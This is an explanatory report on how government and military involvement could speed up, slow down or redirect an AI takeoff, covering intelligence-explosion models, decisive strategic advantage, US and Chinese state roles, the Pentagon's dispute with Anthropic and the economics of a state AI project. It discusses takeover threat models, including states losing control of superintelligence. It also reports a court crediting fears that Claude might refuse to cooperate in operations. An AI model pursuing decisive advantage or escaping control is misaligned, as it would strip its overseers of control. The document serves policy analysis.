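# How state and military involvement would change the speed and control of AI takeoff

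## What are AI takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and state involvement?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence advances from roughly the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, to superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject call a takeoff fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. Since 29 September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general, including systems much less capable than human experts.

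No AI takeoff has happened yet, and many researchers doubt that a fast one is possible. If a takeoff does happen, it will probably start inside a frontier developer, an organisation that trains some of the most capable AI models. Today these are mostly private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments buy and test their products, and increasingly try to steer the companies. A state or its military could go much further and run AI development itself.

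### The feedback loop

The best-known route to a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, so each advance speeds up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

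*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version of the loop in two steps. AI systems take over research tasks, which enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. That is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, compared with the few thousand people whom frontier companies employ. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

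The feedback loop runs fastest in software, because a developer can start using a better model almost at once, while better chips take years to design and build. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore distinguishes a software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips.

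### When progress accelerates: the parameter r

Better AI adds to the research workforce, but new ideas also become harder to find. Whether a feedback loop speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Davidson and his co-authors measure this balance with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For AI software, the output is the software level, which is roughly how much useful work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. The input is all the research effort so far, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people.

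Suppose AI does all the research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software level, the AI workforce doubles with it, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 2, the same doubling of effort quadruples the software level. The workforce then grows faster than the problems get harder, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

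Davidson and colleagues use human population as an example of the accelerating case. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth sped up because more people meant more farmers and more inventors of farming methods. It has slowed since the late 1960s, which shows that r can fall. In AI, r must eventually fall as software nears physical limits, so a full plot of progress would be S-shaped.

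Chan and colleagues turn this into a forecast with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the software level and E is research labour. λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. The historical estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI research, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Under full automation E grows in proportion to A, and each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, close to the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. If λ were 0.71 instead, r would be 0.7 and each doubling would take 23% longer than the last. Starting from the same 4.5 months, the tenth would take more than two years.

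Whether progress accelerates therefore depends heavily on r, which is poorly known. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* mostly criticizes the quality of such data. Their central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. The estimate of λ is also unusually high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas growth theory usually keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. One possible reason, which Chan and colleagues raise, is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes some of the effect of computing power to researchers. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would vanish, though a proper re-estimate would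 change β too. The true r could also be higher than estimated, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

Ord points out that even with a high r, the generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes, would limit speed. (He uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 exactly where λ equals β.) In simple equations with r above 1, capability reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord proves that this cannot happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and a large training run can now take three months or more. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it comes in steps.

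Other constraints on takeoff are harder to quantify. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. A few tasks that resist automation could also hold up all the rest. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) notes a further criticism, from the philosopher David Thorstad among others, that the argument rests on growth assumptions with too little support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of human-level AI. Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, and at about 90% for all three loops together. Both of their estimates leave out regulation and every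 other human decision to slow down, so they omit the ways a state could slow takeoff.

### Where the loop stood in late 2026

The research group METR (2026) tracks AI by the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, that length at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. It also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% in March (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In September the company nonetheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress, but on 5 November METR published an outside assessment, based on Anthropic's internal data, that found signs of faster progress. The Indian Express'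 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the change to AI.

That is the best public evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but outsiders cannot check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. A twofold speed-up is also not an intelligence explosion, because humans still direct the research, and the model with r describes what happens after they stop. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive,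 yet progress only doubled. Either the staff overestimated their productivity gain, or the pace of progress depends heavily on something other than their labour, perhaps computing power.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff speed matters to states because it changes how much advantage a lead gives. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose two projects are on the accelerating path above, with r at 1.4, and the second is 4.5 months behind the first. At the start, the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's. About 17 months later, the follower is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader's software is more than twenty times as good.

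In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how such a gap might end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blunter definition, superiority sufficient for "complete world domination".

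A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than an ordinary military edge. Suppose a navy's AI found enemy submarines twice as often as before. The navy would win more battles, and its government could drive a harder bargain. But if even a few missile submarines stayed hidden, the enemy could still destroy the country's cities, so there would be demands the government dared not make. The advantage would become decisive only if the AI let the navy find and sink all of the missile submarines while the enemy's other nuclear forces were also unable to strike back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the fear that AI could make this possible, as well as the reply of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

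### Degrees of state involvement

"State involvement" covers arrangements that have little in common. The table orders them by how much of the decision-making typically passes from the company to the state. In the table, "model weights" means the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, so whoever copies the file has the model. A "centralised project" is one state-led effort that pools the compute, staff and models of several frontier developers.

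| Role of the state | What the state does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to models and negotiates terms of use | What to train, and whether to sell |
| Reviewer of models | Tests models for dangerous abilities, before or after release | What to train, and when to release unless the law provides a veto |
| Security partner | Warns of spies and hackers, vets staff, helps to guard model weights | Research aims and products, under stricter rules on access |
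| Holder of priority powers over production | Orders suppliers to fill certain contracts first, for instance for chips or power equipment | Research aims, but not its place in the queue |
| Shareholder | Owns part of the company, perhaps with a board seat | Daily management |
| Director of a centralised project | Sets the goals and allocates the pooled compute and staff | Little beyond how to carry out its share |
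| Owner | Holds the weights and data centres and employs the researchers | Nothing, except as a contractor |

Governments need not climb these steps in order, and a government's formal role can be a poor guide to its influence. A state with a small shareholding may have less influence than a reviewer with the power to block a release. Chan and colleagues mostly propose tools for a reviewer: compulsory reports on how much research AI does, tests before a company uses a model internally, and auditors who work inside the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. But they also suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. A government that set such a limit would control the speed of a takeoff without owning shares in any AI company. Near the other end of the steps, the US-China Economic and Security Review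 Commission, an advisory body to Congress, proposed in 2024 a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Military use of AI differs from military development of it. An army that uses a commercial model to sort intelligence reports or plan supply routes is a customer. It may fight better, and it adds to the developer's income, but this does not necessarily make the next model arrive sooner. In military development, the armed forces pay for, direct or carry out the training of frontier models, and so have a say over compute, staff and secrecy. A company adapting a model to classified data falls somewhere between the two. Military use can be dangerous even without a takeoff. For example, two sides that automate their forces could lose time to think in a crisis. A civilian ministry could also run a centralised project without military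 involvement.

People who argue for or against a larger state role usually rely on one of two claims. The first is that states change the speed of takeoff. A government can bring money, electricity and chips that no company could obtain alone, but it can also bring secrecy, procedure and outright prohibitions, so its involvement could speed takeoff up or slow it down, by an uncertain amount. The second is that states change who controls the result: which officials, officers or executives decide what a superintelligent system does, and which courts, legislatures or rival states can stop them. This claim rests on the assumption that somebody will be in control. According to Amadori and colleagues, that assumption separates those who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the others from those who expect every state to lose control of it.

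## How involved are governments and militaries in frontier AI now?

As far as outsiders can tell, no government trains a frontier model itself. As of early December 2026, almost all frontier developers are private companies in the United States and China, and both governments deal with them mainly as customers and reviewers. A secret state programme is possible but would be hard to hide, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity, and researchers whose departure from private companies would attract notice.

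| Role of the state | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Agreements with at least seven companies for classified work | Military tenders for systems built on commercial models |
| Reviewer of models | Voluntary early access, under an order of June 2026 | Compulsory security assessment of many public AI services, since 2023 |
| Security partner | Planned help with vetting, threat intelligence and data-centre security | Reported advice to leading researchers to avoid travel to the United States |
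| Holder of priority powers over production | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026 | Pressure on data centres to use Chinese chips |
| Shareholder | Preliminary talks with AI companies, reported in June 2026 | City-owned funds with shares in the developer Zhipu |
| Director of a centralised project | None known | None known |
| Owner of a frontier developer | None known | None known |

The US government can apply more pressure through the forms of involvement in the upper rows than the American column shows. In 2026, when it owned no part of Anthropic, it shut the company out of military supply chains, and its export restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer for more than two weeks.

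### The Manhattan Project proposal and the Genesis Mission

The most ambitious American proposal is still the Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put forward in 2024. The commission asked for long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for the supplies they need. These requests were milder than the centralised project the comparison suggests, because the companies would have kept running the research while the state became a much larger customer with priority powers over production. Congress has not created the programme.

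In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee's subjects include AGI, but its job is to study and plan, not to develop models.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, comes closer to a state-run AI project. His order compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models for particular sciences, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The government would therefore own some scientific AI, but not a general-purpose model that rivals Claude or GPT. Private developers take part as partners, and the mission does not pool their staff and compute.

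In June 2026 Trump extended the Genesis Mission to security work. His directive on military and intelligence AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through the mission, including with private companies.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Trump signed that directive on 5 June, and it makes private companies the normal source of the government's AI. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source models, but they may customise models or develop AI internally where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. Trump gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that soldiers and intelligence officers get the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers.

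The policy also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, weaken or materially change a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The security services are to offer willing developers threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint tests for weaknesses and better protection for data centres.

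The White House also ordered a plan for high-security computing centres. Their stated purpose is to support advanced AI systems "operating at scale", which suggests running models more than training them. The same buildings and chips could still help a later government train its own models.

Military use has grown quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI. Before the platform launched, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley wanted the Pentagon to use the commercial dominance of American companies, and he rejected calls for a slowdown as unilateral disarmament.

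In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies for classified work, including planning operations and targeting weapons. Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection. Anthropic was not among them, although it had said in 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks.

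### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the two sides came into conflict over its terms. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

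In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to retaliate against Anthropic in two ways. The first was to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put certain orders first. The government would then have been a customer with the legal power to demand priority. The second was to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries. The threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous.

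The government chose to exclude Anthropic. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. Anthropic challenged the use of each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

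On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. She found it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

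The courts ruled differently mostly because they applied different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California judge read her statute as requiring a bad motive, and found none. The appeals court read the second statute as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk. It accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use.

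The appeals court also relied on Anthropic training Claude and being able, in theory, to update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its own models and can update them, so that part of the reasoning could apply to almost any developer. In October, seventeen former national security officials raised a related objection, warning that companies would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

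Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to it. Morse based this on the court having reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

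The Pentagon has not softened its position. On the same day, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader description of the limits than Anthropic's own. But the exclusion has not been complete. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

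The dispute changed who may set limits on military use, but it does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's research. The whole contract was worth less than 0.5% of the company's annualized revenue in May, which was $47 billion. By its own estimate, Anthropic has lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* also reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, the largest sum any company has raised that way, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cut it off from capital.

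### Review before release

On 2 June, three days before the military directive, Trump signed an order that made the government a reviewer of the most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

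The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, so the public may get it later still. News reports often describe this simply as a review 30 days before release. The order lets the government look at a model but not veto its release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Industry helped to weaken the plan. Trump was due on 21 May to sign an earlier version that allowed up to 90 days for review. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned him to argue that such a long review would slow American companies against China (Buntz, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, 2026). Some in the industry wanted only 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*,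 2026). In a takeoff where software doubles every few months, the difference between 14 and 90 days would matter a lot. For now, a developer can avoid any delay by not taking part in the review.

Ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, however, the government held back a model by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a related model for a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly used export controls to make the company deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Harris and Cho recount that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned. The episode suggests that existing export law can give the government a near-veto over a product, at least temporarily.

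Neither the June order nor the export controls were designed to regulate how developers use AI to do AI research. A developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, and the order does not limit this. A ban on foreign nationals could disrupt research if it covered a company's foreign staff, but a reviewer who wanted to slow an intelligence explosion would need much more direct power over how developers use their models internally.

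### Talk of shareholdings

Also in early June, Trump said he would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares, Buntz reports, citing Reuters and the news site NOTUS. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a law that would take stakes through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, paid in shares. A government with half the votes could choose a company's directors, but a fund that holds shares only to collect dividends has little influence on research.

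Some people in the industry also support full state ownership, at least in theory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September several AI companies had reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower progress. Trump ruled out federal regulation and turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It calls for risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on what the companies' models can do. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the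 accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump called it self-policing.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials named after the government's new term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter, but the group's work also covers finance, farming, water supplies and civil liberties.

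The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael, who is fighting Anthropic over its terms of use, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and other failures, so he will also receive Anthropic's reports.

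Those reports could become compulsory. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter includes considering a legal duty to report. Kupor has gone further, saying officials would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports his idea that independent auditors could examine the companies and report to their boards, while officials keep the power to check and enforce. That would make the government a much stronger reviewer than it is today. Kupor also opposed any broad slowdown, because he expects rivals to carry on.

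The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's link to the Force. It also advises on legislation, with instructions to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force can help punish theft or fraud but has no role in deciding which models companies may train.

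A president can widen or drop most of these arrangements on his own until Congress acts, and Congress could make more lasting changes than any presidential order. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and in September Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI until safeguards exist. AI was also an issue in the campaign for the 3 November midterms, partly because of public anger over data centres, as CNN reported in *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, about six weeks before the Force's deadline.

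### China

The Chinese state does more than the American state to fund and direct its AI industry. In 2024 it set up the third round of its main chip fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. A national AI fund followed in 2025, and funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai bought shares in Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers. Since 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. The assessment largely covers political content, so even a strict review may not check closely for dangerous abilities.

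American export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips, and Beijing's long-term aim is an industry that doesn't need them. Press reports in 2025 said that regulators had told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. This policy probably slows Chinese developers in the short run because they must use weaker hardware. If it creates a strong domestic chip industry, it could later help China speed up AI development, and it would make foreign pressure less effective.

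China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buys commercial AI much as the Pentagon does. In 2025 tenders, it sought systems built on models from DeepSeek, a private company that publishes its model weights. Anyone can download those weights, so the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without any say over how the company trains the next one. The tenders are therefore evidence that the PLA uses commercial models, but little evidence that it is involved in developing them.

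It is less clear whether the Chinese government is aiming at superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second would cover today's chatbots. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of a path to superintelligence. Companies made these statements, not the government, but a large Chinese company would be unlikely to pursue such a goal for long against the party's wishes.

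China's official plans emphasise the adoption of AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the government issued in August 2025, covers industry, science, public services and daily life, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. US intelligence agencies' threat assessment for 2026, summarised in Verkkouutiset's *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi*, also describes China as driving AI adoption on a large scale at home and abroad, with the help of government funding, data and a large pool of talent. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

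That is the more convincing reading of the public evidence, but it is a judgement about present policy. A government that wanted to hide a race would also publish plans about factories and hospitals. More importantly, China's leaders could change course without starting from nothing, because the chips, power stations and engineers the country needs for widespread adoption would also be useful for a centralised project.

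### Other states

Few other countries have a developer near the frontier. France has Mistral, a private company. Some public bodies train their own large models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese government backs, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. These institutions show that a state can run AI development directly, but their models are not among the most capable in the world.

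## Could a government project make AI progress faster?

A government project could probably bring the next stage of AI forward by several months, and perhaps by more than a year, mainly by combining the computing power of several developers. Keeping progress faster year after year would be harder, because the country would have to add chips and power stations faster than private companies already plan to.

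### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a US government project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic) by the end of 2027. They assume that the project combines private companies' compute and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. The run would use roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, released in 2023, and 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote. On the existing trend, a run of that size would come about two years later.

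The calculation starts with the budget. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in the economy of 2025, and NASA's peak in the Apollo years at 0.8%, or $244 billion. They use the larger figure and assume that the project spends it every year for three years. A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware. The rest buys chips that start with the computing per dollar of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and improve by 30% a year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, with low-precision arithmetic that doubles the number of operations:

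0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho check this against Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, and running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

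The budget is generous by historical standards. Apollo spending, excluding the rest of NASA, peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to Stine's (2009) report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Halving the budget in the formula gives about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, still almost 3,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

Berg and Ho looked mainly at physical limits and took money and political support for granted. They also name several things that could make the estimate wrong. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also cut off its chips. A buyer on this scale could drive up prices. Developers also normally do a series of test runs before training a much larger model, and these take time however many chips they own. Time has since become the biggest problem, because the formula needs three years of purchases and only thirteen months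 remain until the end of 2027. A project that started now could meet that deadline only by taking over chips that companies have already bought.

### Money

Private companies now spend far more on AI than Epoch's project would have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital spending plans for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion as of the end of October. *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) puts AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. That implies a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the four companies' plans equal about 2.3% of GDP.

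| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% |
| Epoch's hypothetical AI project, each year | 0.8% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 | 1.8% |
| Capital spending plans of the four companies, 2026 | 2.3% |
| AI investment in the United States, 2028 (Goldman Sachs forecast) | 2.8% |

The 2.3% overstates American AI spending, because the four companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and put some of their data centres abroad. Goldman Sachs corrects for this by subtracting what the largest cloud companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, and by using the locations of announced projects. It also adds spending by other companies that invest in AI. The corrected figure is still more than four times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Meta's plan, the smallest of the four, is about 0.4%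 of GDP.

Spending as a share of GDP measures the burden on the economy but is a poor measure of what the money achieves. The Manhattan Project spent everything on one goal, whereas AI companies duplicate one another's work and use many of their chips to serve customers. A government could therefore fund a larger training run with the same national spending by concentrating it.

Adding public money to private spending would do less. Suppose the government spent an extra 0.8% of GDP, about $260 billion a year, which is twice Apollo's share of GDP. If chip prices did not rise, American AI investment would go up by about 45%. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it rises by 45% in about five months anyway, so the programme would put the country roughly five months ahead.

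Companies are getting closer to the limit of what they can fund, though. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow this year for the first time. They are turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit to cover the difference. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results.

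Investors also want evidence of a return before they fund the next step. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that this will make companies scale up gradually, releasing a product and seeing what it earns before deciding how much more to spend. A government could skip that wait, since it can borrow on its own credit and need not earn a profit. So public money would matter most if private investors became unwilling to keep spending. That has not happened yet. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Tennessee data centres in 2027, which is more than the annual budget of Epoch's national project.

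### Chips and priority orders

Even a well-funded government project could not buy chips that have not been made. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified two production bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Manufacturers have expanded production a great deal since. Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. But delays persist. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

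A government can use priority orders to have its own project supplied first. The Manhattan Project had a special priority rating for supplies, and Berg and Ho note that officials invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Such an order could make Nvidia fill the government's contracts before those of a social media company. The project would get its chips sooner by delaying deliveries to other buyers, and the total number of chips would stay the same.

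The orders would also have limited reach, because most data-centre investment is spent on imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that for this reason the data-centre boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most important parts, and the US government cannot simply order a foreign factory to run a new production line. It could put pressure on the American companies that design the chips, or negotiate with the governments concerned. It could also pay for factories at home, or promise to buy their output for years ahead so that manufacturers would risk expanding. That would increase the total supply, but a chip factory takes years to build, so the extra chips might come too late to speed up the takeoff.

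### Electricity and permits

Electricity causes much of the delay in AI projects, though it is a small part of their cost. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a training campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American households, costs $8.2 billion. Only about $0.4 billion of that is for additional power infrastructure. A developer could pay twice as much for its power supply without changing its budget much, but it would still have to wait for a grid connection, a transmission line or a turbine.

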